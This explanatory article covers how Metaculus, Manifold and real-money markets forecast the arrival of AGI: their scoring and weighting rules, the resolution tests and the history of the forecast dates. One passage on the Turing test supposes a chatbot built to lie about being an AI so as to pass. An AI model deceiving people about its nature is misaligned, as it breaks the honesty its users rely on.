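# What Metaculus, Manifold and prediction markets forecast for the arrival of AGI

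## How forecasting sites and betting markets produce a date or a probability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. That definition is too loose to settle a bet, so each forecasting site writes its own. Their forecasts therefore refer to different events, but people who quote them usually give only a year or a percentage, without the definition.

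Most of these numbers come from four sites. Metaculus, started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, is a forecasting site where users give probabilities without betting. Manifold is a betting market that uses play money. Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where people bet real money. Because the sites use different methods, the same beliefs about AI can produce a date of 2030 on one site and 2036 on another.

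### Metaculus: many curves, one date

To forecast when something will happen, a Metaculus user shapes a curve that spreads probability over a range of dates, using sliders to set where the curve peaks and how wide it is. Someone who expects either a quick arrival or a very long wait can combine up to five curves and weight them. If the range has an open end, the user can put some of the probability after the last date.

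Metaculus users stake nothing, but the site scores their forecasts. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability a user gave to the actual outcome, and a worked example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows why this rewards honesty. If a user privately believes that the answer to a yes/no question has an 80% chance of being yes, entering 80% earns +68 points for a yes and −132 for a no, for an expected score of +28. Entering 90% instead earns +85 or −232, which lowers the expected score to +21. Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, argued in early 2023 that this makes the site a scientific platform and not a market, with cash used mainly for prizes in some tournaments and to pay forecasters on policy projects.

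The incentive is weaker for AGI than for most subjects. Metaculus averages a user's score over the whole planned life of a question, and if the question ends early, the remaining time counts as zero. (Otherwise users could game the system by forecasting a high probability early on, when only a "yes" can end the question.) The site's harder AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. It requires a single AI system to pass a series of tests, including a robotic one. If a system passed them in 2030, a user who had forecast from the first day would have about ten years of scores averaged with some 170 years of zeros, so points are probably not why people forecast on this question.

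The site then turns everyone's curves into a single forecast, the community prediction. The recipe in Metaculus' *FAQ* keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest (n = N). Each forecast gets a weight that grows with its number:

$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

On a yes/no question, the community prediction is the weighted median of the users' percentages. On a date question, the site blends the curves themselves. The general form of such a blend appears in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), a study that used Metaculus forecasts:

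$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m f_m(x)$$

Here $f_m$ is user $m$'s curve and $\pi_m$ is that user's share of the total weight. The weights in the community prediction depend only on recency, though the mpox study allowed for weights that also reflect past accuracy.

Suppose three users have forecast the chance that AGI arrives before 2031. The oldest forecast is 20%, the next 40% and the newest 70%. The formula gives these forecasts about 22%, 33% and 45% of the weight, so the weighted average is about 49%. A plain average would be 43%.

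Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with N forecasters, about √N of them need to enter or update a forecast to shift the community prediction substantially. This follows from the weighting formula, which gives a forecast k places behind the newest roughly $e^{-k/(2\sqrt{N})}$ times the newest one's weight. The number of recent forecasts that hold a given share of the weight therefore grows roughly with √N. The general question had about 1,900 forecasters in late 2026, so √N was about 44. If all 1,900 forecasts were still active, the newest 44 would hold about 40% of the weight and the newest 190 about 90%.

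A few dozen keen users who revise their probability curves after a new model comes out can move the published date even if nobody else updates. This keeps the forecast current, but it also means the date can shift because different people are active on the site, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. This question runs from 2020 to 2199, so that takes about 18 years. Until then, old forecasts stay in the combined forecast and the forecaster count, and only the weighting formula reduces their influence.

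Older articles sometimes quote the "Metaculus Prediction", a separate figure that also weighted users by their track records. Metaculus retired it in November 2024. The loss in accuracy looks small, since on questions that ended in 2021 it had a Brier score (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction.

Readers usually see three dates taken from the blended curve. On October 26, 2026, Metaculus showed a date of November 8, 2030 for the general question, with a range from March 26, 2028 to October 2036. The first date is the median, meaning that the crowd put half of its probability before it and half after. The other two are the quartiles. The crowd gave a 25% chance to arrival before late March 2028 and a 25% chance to arrival after October 2036 (or never), so it gave a 50% chance that the true date would fall outside the published range.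 The early end of the range is about two and a half years before the median and the late end is almost six years after it, because the forecast can't extend into the past but has no limit on how late AGI could arrive.

### Manifold: prices from a pool of shares

Manifold users buy shares instead of entering a probability. They use mana, the site's play money, which can't be converted into cash, according to Manifold's *FAQ*. A YES share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO share does the reverse.

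Manifold introduces prediction markets with a bet between two people. If one puts up $70 on "yes" and the other $30 on "no", and the winner takes the $100, the stakes imply a 70% chance of "yes". On a site with thousands of small markets, there is often no second person to bet against, so a program called an automated market maker takes the other side. It trades from a pool of shares, which the market's creator funds with the fee for opening the market, according to EA Forum's *Manifold Markets*.

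In yes/no markets opened since March 2022, the program sets prices by keeping a weighted geometric mean of the pool constant, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*. If the pool has A YES shares and B NO shares, and the creator opened the market at probability p, then $A^{p}B^{1-p}$ must stay the same after every trade. For a market that opens at 50%, A × B stays constant, and the price of a YES share is B / (A + B).

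Take a pool of 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares, and ignore fees:

1. The product is 1,000,000 and the price is 1,000 / 2,000, or 50%.
2. A user bets 100 mana on YES. The program turns the 100 mana into 100 YES and 100 NO shares, which it can do safely because one of each always pays exactly 1 mana. The pool now has 1,100 of both.
3. The program hands the user YES shares until the product is back to 1,000,000. With 1,100 NO shares in the pool, that leaves 909.09 YES shares, so the user receives 190.91.
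4. The new price is 1,100 / (1,100 + 909.09), or about 54.8%.

The user has paid about 0.52 mana per share and will collect 190.91 mana if the event happens. Anyone who thinks 54.8% is too high can now expect to profit by buying NO, which pushes the price back down. The argument for reading the price as a probability is that it should settle where nobody sees a bet worth making. A bet moves the price more when the pool is smaller. With only 100 YES and 100 NO shares in the pool, the same 100-mana bet would have moved the price from 50% to 80%.

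Users can also leave standing offers at a price they choose. A new bet fills against those offers first and then against the pool, according to CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review*.

A yes/no market gives a percentage. To give a date, a market has to spread the betting over many possible years, so that the prices together form a distribution much like a Metaculus curve. Unlike Metaculus, Manifold summarizes this distribution with an expected year, which is the mean, calculated by multiplying each year by its probability and adding up the results. In April 2026, Manifold's copy of the general question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, showed "2,036.38 expected".

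For AGI, the mean and the median can be far apart. The Metaculus dates from October 2026 divide the crowd's probability into quarters. Taking the middle of each span puts the first three at roughly mid-2027, mid-2029 and mid-2033. The last quarter covers everything after October 2036. If it averages 2055, the mean of the four is 2036.4, almost exactly Manifold's figure, although the median is still November 2030. If it averages 2090, the mean rises to 2045 and the median doesn't change. The gap of more than five years between the Metaculus and Manifold headline numbers is therefore no evidence that the two crowds disagreed, though this doesn't prove that they agreed.

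Whether the median or the mean is the better summary depends on what it's for. In an online discussion called *Metaculus and medians*, one participant complained that medians hide the upper tail of a forecast, and with it the people who expect extreme outcomes. That complaint is fair for epidemic forecasts, where the worst outcomes account for most of the harm. Someone replied that an expected value, or mean, would be silly for Metaculus's easier AGI question, on "weakly general" AI. Because forecast dates can extend a century or more, a small group of doubters can pull the mean past the year that most of the crowd expects.

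### Polymarket and Kalshi: prices from an order book

Polymarket and Kalshi each keep an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices, instead of using a pool to set the price. A trade happens when two offers match. OutcomeX, a smaller venue, uses the same design. According to its *FAQ*, it fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. An order stays open until someone takes the other side or its owner cancels it.

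Suppose a contract pays $1 if some event happens by a deadline, and the best offer to buy it is 12 cents while the best offer to sell it is 14 cents. The 2-cent gap is the spread. A quoted price of 13 cents may be the midpoint between the two offers or the last trade, which could be days old.

People read a price of 13 cents as a 13% chance because that is the chance at which a buyer would break even on average. Someone who buys 100 such contracts on unrelated events spends $13 and gets $1 back for each event that happens, so the buyer breaks even if 13 of them happen. A trader who believes the chance is higher than 13% therefore expects to profit from buying, and one who believes it is lower expects to profit from selling, which amounts to buying the opposite contract for 87 cents.

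This reasoning leaves out the cost of waiting, and the wait for AGI can be long. If a contract settles in three years, the money tied up in it might earn no interest, while a savings account pays 4% a year. Under those conditions, a trader who believes the chance is 13% would pay at most about 11.6 cents for "yes". The trader would bet on "no" only if "yes" cost more than about 22.7 cents, since betting on "no" ties up far more money. At prices in between, the trader does best not to bet, so a price of 20 cents could last a long time even if everyone in the market believed the chance was 13%. Interest on deposits narrows this range and trading fees widen it, but the price for an unlikely and distant event tends to be too high.

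### Who decides the outcome

Each of these numbers is a forecast of how someone will rule on a question. On Metaculus, the site's staff and moderators make that ruling by applying the question's written rules, called resolution criteria. For questions it considers especially important, Metaculus can name an individual or a panel, called a Resolution Council, to decide. The site can also declare an outcome ambiguous, or annul a question whose rules turn out not to cover what happened.

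Manifold normally lets whoever created a market decide how it resolves, and that judgment can be quite personal. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* promised to settle it by whether they would "feel comfortable" calling the winning system AGI. The user behind Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and its sister markets deleted their account, which left traders to discuss what the markets should now follow. In November 2025 a moderator tied a NO outcome on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* to the result of another Manifold market. For YES, the moderator promised only to look into the details when the time came. These changes slightly altered the terms for people who had already bet.

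Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, settles each contract itself under rules it publishes for that contract. Polymarket has relied on an outside system called UMA, in which someone proposes an outcome and posts a deposit, and others can dispute the proposal. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the outcome.

### A capability or an announcement

The general question on Metaculus depends on what a system can do. The words "publicly announced" in its title refer to a system that meets the question's tests, and nobody has to call that system AGI. The AGI contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi pay if a company says it has achieved AGI, whatever its system can do. Some markets mix the two criteria, such as Manifold's *Will AGI AI be released after 2027*, which accepts either credible announcements from major AI labs or peer-reviewed publications as proof.

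Forecasting whether a company will announce AGI takes different knowledge from forecasting what its systems will be able to do. Metaculus once ran a question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. The answer was no, and a good forecaster could have predicted that from OpenAI's legal and publicity concerns while knowing little about what GPT-5 could do. A company could declare AGI with a system that fails the Metaculus tests, or avoid the term even if its system passes them all. So if an announcement contract that ran to March 2028 traded at 13 cents while Metaculus gave a 25% chance of general AI by the same month, both numbers could be right.

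## What must happen for the two Metaculus questions to be settled

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, each requiring a single AI system to pass four tests. The easier question, on "weakly general" AI, covers conversation, common sense, school mathematics and a video game. The general question adds a robotics task and a much longer conversation. Both questions were still open in late 2026, although AI systems could by then do most of what they require.

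### The weakly general question

A Metaculus user called Anthony, evidently the site's co-founder Anthony Aguirre, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on January 18, 2020. According to the question's rules, the tests are easy for a typical college-educated person.

**The Turing test.** The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, last held in 2019, that offered a silver medal for a text-only program that could fool the judges. No program ever won the silver medal. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI side by side. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5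 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. The 73% result is probably enough for a Loebner-style test, though a strict referee could object that five minutes is short.

**The Winograd test.** A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", it means the suitcase. The system must get 90% on a robust set of these, such as Winogrande. Models trained specifically for Winogrande passed 90% years ago. General chatbots took longer, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. AI companies have mostly stopped publishing this score, but the best models of 2026 very likely reach 90%.

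**The SAT test.** The system must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800. OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023, around the 89th percentile, but gave the model the questions as text and added images only where needed. Mathematical ability is no longer in doubt, since OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its 2026 model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems far harder than anything on the SAT.

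Earlier versions of the rules restricted the system's training data. A copy from March 2023, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known*, allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in it. Large models are trained on huge collections of web pages, which contain many old exam papers, and companies rarely reveal what these collections include. A model with a perfect score could therefore have failed this condition, or it could at least have been impossible to prove that the model met it.

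The last test is **Montezuma's Revenge**, a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores an underground maze full of traps, locked doors and skulls. The system must learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms of the first level within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The game is hard for AI that learns by trial and error because it gives few rewards along the way. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, count about 70 correct decisions to reach the key in the first room. An early DeepMind system that did well on many other Atari games scored nothing on this one.

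Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. Specialised programs still need more than that. In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) tested programs that keep an archive of places they have visited and go back to promising ones. About 60% of runs reached all 24 rooms, after a median of 42 to 43 million frames, or almost 200 hours. These programs also had help that the Metaculus rules don't seem to allow. They could reload saved positions, which the standard controls can't do, and they received game information, such as which keys the player held, without having to work it out from the screen.

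Lintunen and Machado's own program, Wayfarer, is closer to the spirit of the test because it learns from the screen and doesn't reload saved positions. It beat the other AI agents in their comparison at this game, but even after training for 200 million frames, about 926 hours, it did no better than the human reference score. A high score wouldn't be enough to pass the test, and finishing the first level might not be either, because a player can do that after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms.

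A general-purpose model might do better than these specialists because it has already learned what keys and ladders are for. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. But the Metaculus rules limit the hours of play, not thinking time, so they may allow a model to pause the game between moves. There seems to be no public run in which such a model visits all 24 rooms.

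### Why three passes by three models are not enough

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had passed three of these four tests, all but the Atari game. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). In March he repeated the count and added that forecasters now expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

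One of the credits looks wrong. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model's best scores were 89.7% on the original Winograd set and 77.7% on Winogrande, so it narrowly missed the threshold on the first and clearly missed it on the second. Later models have since met the threshold, so three is still a reasonable total for what AI can do.

It doesn't settle the question, though, because the rules require "a single unified software system". GPT-3, for example, couldn't see images, so it couldn't have taken the SAT from pictures of the pages. The requirement is meant to stop a developer from bundling a chatbot, a mathematics program and a game player and calling the bundle general. The system should also be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or describe what it sees and its progress while playing a game.

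The "unified system" rule is now a small obstacle for the three tests on Mollick's list, since one model from 2026 could probably pass them all. It matters more for Montezuma's Revenge. Wayfarer can't answer Winograd schema questions, and a chatbot that handed the controls to Wayfarer would look like the kind of bundle that the rule excludes. It's less clear whether a chatbot that wrote and trained its own game-playing program should count. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet 500 mana on NO, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" rule.

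The developers can settle the question without demonstrating all four tests in public if they state confidently and credibly that their system can pass. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which could be well before the vote. For example, if someone shows in 2027 that a model from 2026 meets the rules, the answer might be a date in 2026.

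### The general question

Matthew Barnett, who researches AI forecasting, wrote the general question. Its tests are harder, since the rules specify only that "at least some humans" can complete them.

The Turing test lasts two hours instead of a few minutes, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. It is also adversarial, meaning the organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions, favour the human participants and expose the machine. One pass is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. The rules don't set the number of judges the system must fool. One proposed standard for such tests requires at least half of the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

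The five-minute chats with GPT-4.5 provide little evidence of how a model would do on this test, because a judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer, ask for a voice message, or teach the other party a new game and see how it plays. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a similarly demanding Turing test, was still open in May 2026, so the results from shorter tests had not settled it either.

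For the robotic test, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The developers can give it whatever robot arms and hands it needs, but it has to control them by itself, and it needs to succeed only once.

General-purpose models are getting better at controlling robots. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a trial with a four-legged robot at Anthropic, the AI company Clark co-founded. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks alone, and people working with its help took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did all but one alone in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. The exception was moving a ball into position, the task most like assembly because the robot has to handle an object and not just walk and look around. Fitting many small parts together in the right order is much harder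 than moving a ball, and there seems to be no public demonstration of an AI system building such a model from a kit.

The third test uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, and the system must average at least 90%. OpenAI's o1 model did that in 2024.

An earlier version of the rules, still in Manifold's copy of the question, also required at least 75% in every subject. By March 15, 2026, the text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* included only the 90% average. The old condition may have been harder to meet than it seems because of mistakes in the answer key. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of the questions and found errors in 57% of those on virology. A system that knew virology perfectly could therefore have scored below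 75% in that subject.

The last test is on programming. APPS, another set of problems from Hendrycks and colleagues, has three levels of difficulty, and the system must solve at least 90% of the problems at the middle level, called "interview". Scoring is by top-1 strict accuracy, which means that the system submits one program per problem, rather than writing many and keeping the best, and that program must pass every check. Today's models write software far more complex than these exercises, but developers have moved on to harder tests, and current APPS scores are hard to find. Metaculus has already had this problem with a 2022 question about how well the best systems would score on the easiest level of APPS over the following years. The question closed in September 2025 and still had no official answer in June 2026.

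MMLU is done, APPS probably needs only someone to run it, and the Turing test and the model car remain. Because one system has to pass all four tests, the date of the general question depends on whichever is passed last. Suppose each of the two remaining tests has a 50% chance of being passed by the end of 2030. If they are independent, the chance that both are passed by then is 25%. If the same advances in AI drive both, the chance is closer to 50%, but it can't be higher than that. People who think the median date looks late may be overlooking the requirement that the system also build the car.

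The general question can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts whom Barnett chooses. In Manifold's copy of the rules, the vote is not limited to disputes, so the three voters could in principle settle the question without any announcement from a developer.

### Are these the right tests?

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, objected that passing the weakly general question's four narrow tests would not automate human work. His objection is hard to dispute, since none of the tests involves a project that lasts for days, a colleague who changes the plan or a mistake that costs money.

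The easier question's wording once made the problem worse. Its early text called a system that passed "an artificial general intelligence", and its web address appears to preserve an older title with the same phrase. The general question's address seems to preserve a title that differed mainly in the words "stronger operationalization". Someone who saw only the headline could easily have taken the easier question for a forecast of AI that can do nearly any job. Adding "weakly" to the title helped, but people still quote the date without that word.

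Edits to the tests removed the limit on SAT exams and the 75% minimum in every MMLU subject, which made both questions a little easier to settle. Forecasts that users entered under the older rules can stay in the community prediction for years, so the forecasters in the average weren't all answering exactly the same question. The effect on the dates is probably small, since neither condition was likely to be the last to be met.

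Some people think the Turing test is the hardest item on either list because the judges are adversarial. Unlike a fixed set of questions, a judge can look for a new weak point in every conversation, and needs to find only one. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar case for judges, since AI teams end up tuning their models to published test sets but can't tune them to questions that nobody has written yet. But it also argues that testing whether an AI can do work would be more useful than testing whether it can fool people.

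The other complaint is that a chatbot might fail the test because it is honest rather than because it lacks ability. AI companies generally train their chatbots to admit that they are AI, so a chatbot that follows its makers' rules will say so when a judge sincerely asks. To pass, it would also have to hide how fast it writes and how much it knows. The gap between 73% and 36% for GPT-4.5 suggests that the result depends heavily on whether a model is trying to pass as a person. A company could build a version that is willing to lie for the test, but it has little commercial reason to. In a passage that lennxa quotes in *On Jagged AGI*, Mollick noted that the Turing test was designed as a thought experiment when passing it seemed impossible.

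The tests might also be too easy to prepare for. A developer could fine-tune one model (train it further on selected examples) for all four tests, and it might qualify without being good at much else. The creator of Manifold's market on whether the general question is too weak raised a similar worry, giving the example of a rigid model that can't develop truly new capabilities for itself. The "unified" rule wouldn't exclude such a model. The adversarial Turing test has faults, but it gives some protection, which is a good reason to keep it. Two hours of unpredictable questions should expose a system that has learned only the other three tests.

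Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed to the opposite risk, that the robotic test could hold up the general question long after AI can do office work. If models could replace most accountants and programmers in 2029 but couldn't build the Ferrari until 2035, the question would settle in 2035, six years too late for a reader who cares about jobs done at a computer. Carey's objection implies that the weakly general date could be too early for the same reader.

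Defenders of the tests usually argue that vaguer criteria couldn't be settled at all. For example, the creator of the market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 promised to settle it as YES if "industry experts" agreed that AI had got there. One user wanted to bet but rejected that rule because they considered industry experts biased, and asked for a definition instead. With Metaculus's lists, forecasters know what to look for and outsiders can check most of the results, but people can still argue about whether a Turing test was well designed, whether a robot assembled the car "satisfactorily" and whether a system is unified.

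## How the Metaculus dates moved from 2020 to December 2026

Both Metaculus dates moved sharply earlier after the start of 2022, later during 2025, and earlier again in the second half of 2026. The general question's median was April 4, 2030 in February 2025 and April 15, 2030 on December 6, 2026, although it was in 2033 for much of the time in between.

### The weakly general date

Some old figures are easy to assign to the wrong question because people wrote only "AGI" without saying which question they meant. Leong (2022) reported in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* on April 12 that the date had dropped six years to 2036. A commenter added that it had been 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021.

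These figures very probably belong to the weakly general question. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the general question's date was about 50 years away in 2020, which doesn't fit a reading of 2032 that August. Six days after Leong's post, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) that everyone was talking about the weakly general question. The next day, the blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) gave that question's date as 2033, with an update to 2029, which continues the fall from 2036.

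Metaculus had also asked its users to predict how the date would move, in *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first artificial general intelligence to be developed and demonstrated?* (2020). It opened five weeks before the general question, so it presumably refers to the weakly general one. When it closed in late April 2022, the median guess was May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. The answer nine weeks later was June 2030, almost five years earlier than the median guess.

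Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* records both Metaculus dates as they stood on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for weakly general AI moved about 25 years earlier between early 2020 and July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

| Day of reading | Median | Quartiles | Source |
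|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Leong |
| April 12, 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| July 1, 2022 | June 2030 (top forecasters) | | Metaculus |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | | Hadshar |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| January 28, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | September 10, 2025 to October 5, 2029 | Metaculus |
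| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | January 9, 2026 to June 5, 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | | Metaculus |
| November 16, 2025 | November 21, 2027 | | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | | Metaculus |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | November 11, 2026 to March 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029 | Metaculus |

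Mollick was roughly right when he remarked in March 2026 that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT. The forecast date was no earlier than it had been in October 2022, but it may not have been later either, because the October 2022 forecast is recorded only as a year.

### The general date

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gives an approximate Metaculus forecast from March 2023, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* gives one from February 2026.

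| Day of reading | Median | Quartiles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* |
| October 31, 2022 | 2040 | | Hadshar |
| March 24, 2023 | about 2033 | | Leong |
| February 22, 2025 | April 4, 2030 | October 10, 2026 to April 18, 2038 | Metaculus |
| June 2025 | July 2033 | | Metaculus |
| October 30, 2025 | June 2033 | October 13, 2028 to June 2045 | Metaculus |
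| February 26, 2026 | April 2033 | | Longterm Wiki |
| June 20, 2026 | February 2033 | March 20, 2029 to June 2041 | Metaculus |
| October 26, 2026 | November 8, 2030 | March 26, 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |
| December 6, 2026 | April 15, 2030 | | Metaculus |

The weakly general date slipped gradually in 2025, while the general date jumped by more than three years between February and June and then hardly moved for a year.

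### When a date should move

A forecaster's median date for AGI should sometimes move later, even if they haven't changed their mind about anything. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI each year until it arrives. The chance that AGI hasn't arrived after $n$ years is $0.9^n$, which falls to one half after about 6.6 years, so in January 2026 their median is mid-2032. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2026, the median wait in January 2027 is still 6.6 years, and the median date moves to mid-2033.

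To keep the median at mid-2032, the forecaster would have to raise the yearly chance to about 11.7%. So an unchanged date means people expect faster progress than before.

The weakly general question followed this pattern closely. Its median was about 22 months away in January 2025 and about 24 months away in June 2026. The forecast date slipped by a year and a half mostly because time passed, so the slip is poor evidence that forecasters lost confidence in AI.

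In January 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the date would fall before September 10, 2025, but that day passed with the question still open. Removing that quarter of the distribution and rescaling the rest gives a new median of about February 2028. The actual median was April 2027 at the end of August and October 2027 two months later, so it moved less than the passage of time alone would justify. Some forecasters may have come to expect an earlier date, or they may not have updated their forecasts.

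On the general question, the forecast date barely moved between June 2025 and June 2026, but the wait shrank from about eight years to less than seven. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the shorter wait implies that this chance rose from about 8% to 10%. The passing of time explains very little of the jump in early 2025. In February 2025 the crowd gave only a 25% chance of AGI before October 2026, so it can have given very little chance of AGI by June 2025. Either forecasters changed their minds or different people were forecasting.

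### New models or new forecasters

In an April 2022 comment on Leong's post, the economist Basil Halperin asked whether existing forecasters had moved their dates earlier or new people had joined who expected AGI sooner. He pointed out that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. He argued that both kinds of shift would be equally informative in a real-money market, but that on a forecasting site, a shift caused by new forecasters could just reflect a change in the composition of the crowd.

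The newcomers could easily have moved the date on their own. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, 70 people who forecast after the other 284 would hold about 87% of the weight under the present formula. In a betting market, existing traders could have bet the price back to where it was, but earlier forecasters on Metaculus have to update their forecasts to keep their influence.

AI news also contributed to the drop. Leong attributed it to recent research papers, and a commenter suggested PaLM, a large language model that Google had just announced. But in a 2023 discussion of the general question under Leong's second post, the writer Gwern noticed that the date had drifted later throughout 2021 and seemed to reverse direction that December, before PaLM and the other well-known models of 2022. Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to identify the month.

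The evidence that people changed their minds is better for 2025, because individuals also moved their dates, which a change in who was forecasting can't explain. The forecasting company FutureSearch compared the AGI dates of several prominent forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025, as did the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in early 2026.

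The fall in late 2026 also looks more like a reaction to news than a change in who was forecasting. The general question's median fell by 27 months between June and October, but few people can have joined in that time, because the question had about 1,900 forecasters in both months. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. According to Metaculus, by December users had listed a forecast from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group among the reasons to expect an earlier date. The forecast's title announced that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably happen in 2027 after all. Who was forecasting could still matter, because the people who updated may have been the ones most impressed by the news.

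### A straight line to October 2025

In a March 2023 comment on Leong's post, Gabe M fitted a straight line to the past forecasts for the general question, using code by the AI researcher Rylan Schaeffer. The line fell by 5.5 years per calendar year. If the trend continued, the predicted date and the current date would meet on October 9, 2025.

That October passed with the question still open and its median in mid-2033. The line already looked unreliable in 2023. Its slope and end point imply a date of about 2040 for March 2023, when the actual median was about 2033. Gabe M also tried a line that began in 2022. It fitted the latest date much better, but it fell by 16 years per calendar year and reached AGI on 31 October 2023. The result therefore depended heavily on where the line started. Another commenter noted that the same data could show one steep drop in early 2022 and little change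 afterwards.

The idea itself is also flawed. A forecaster who believed that the median would fall to October 2025 should have entered that date immediately. A crowd that uses its information well changes its forecast when something surprises it, and a straight line assumes that surprises will keep coming at the same rate and in the same direction.

### Two oddities in the October 2026 dates

On October 26, 2026, the lower quartile for the weakly general question was September 23, 2026, about a month earlier. Taken literally, this forecast means the crowd saw at least a 25% chance that a system meeting the rules had already appeared, though the question was still open.

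Old forecasts may be part of the reason, since Metaculus keeps them for years and their curves include dates that have since passed. But in June the lower quartile had been November 11, 2026, and unchanged forecasts can't move it earlier. Some people must have entered new forecasts with more probability in the recent past. That can be reasonable, because the official date can be well before the ruling. These forecasters may think an existing model can already pass all four tests, including Montezuma's Revenge.

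A reader who is sure that no existing system qualifies can exclude the probability assigned to dates that have already passed. This moves the median to around the summer of 2028, almost a year later than the published median.

The other oddity comes from *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), a question by the Metaculus user casens about the wait between weakly general AI and superintelligence. The median answer on October 26 was 28.1 months. Adding that to the forecast of September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI gives early January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for general AI. That order seems backwards, since a superintelligent system should be able to hold a two-hour conversation and build a model car.

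Adding the medians for each stage of a project can give the wrong median for the whole. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, which suggests a total of two. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 36%, so at least one will probably take ten, and the median for the whole project is 11 years.

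The Metaculus forecasts are lopsided in the same way. The quartiles for the wait between weak AGI and superintelligence were 8.45 and 117 months (almost ten years). If the length of that wait doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives, a rough calculation puts the median for superintelligence around 2032, after general AI. Adding the median wait to the median date for weak AGI would give the exact median for superintelligence only if a later arrival always meant a longer wait.

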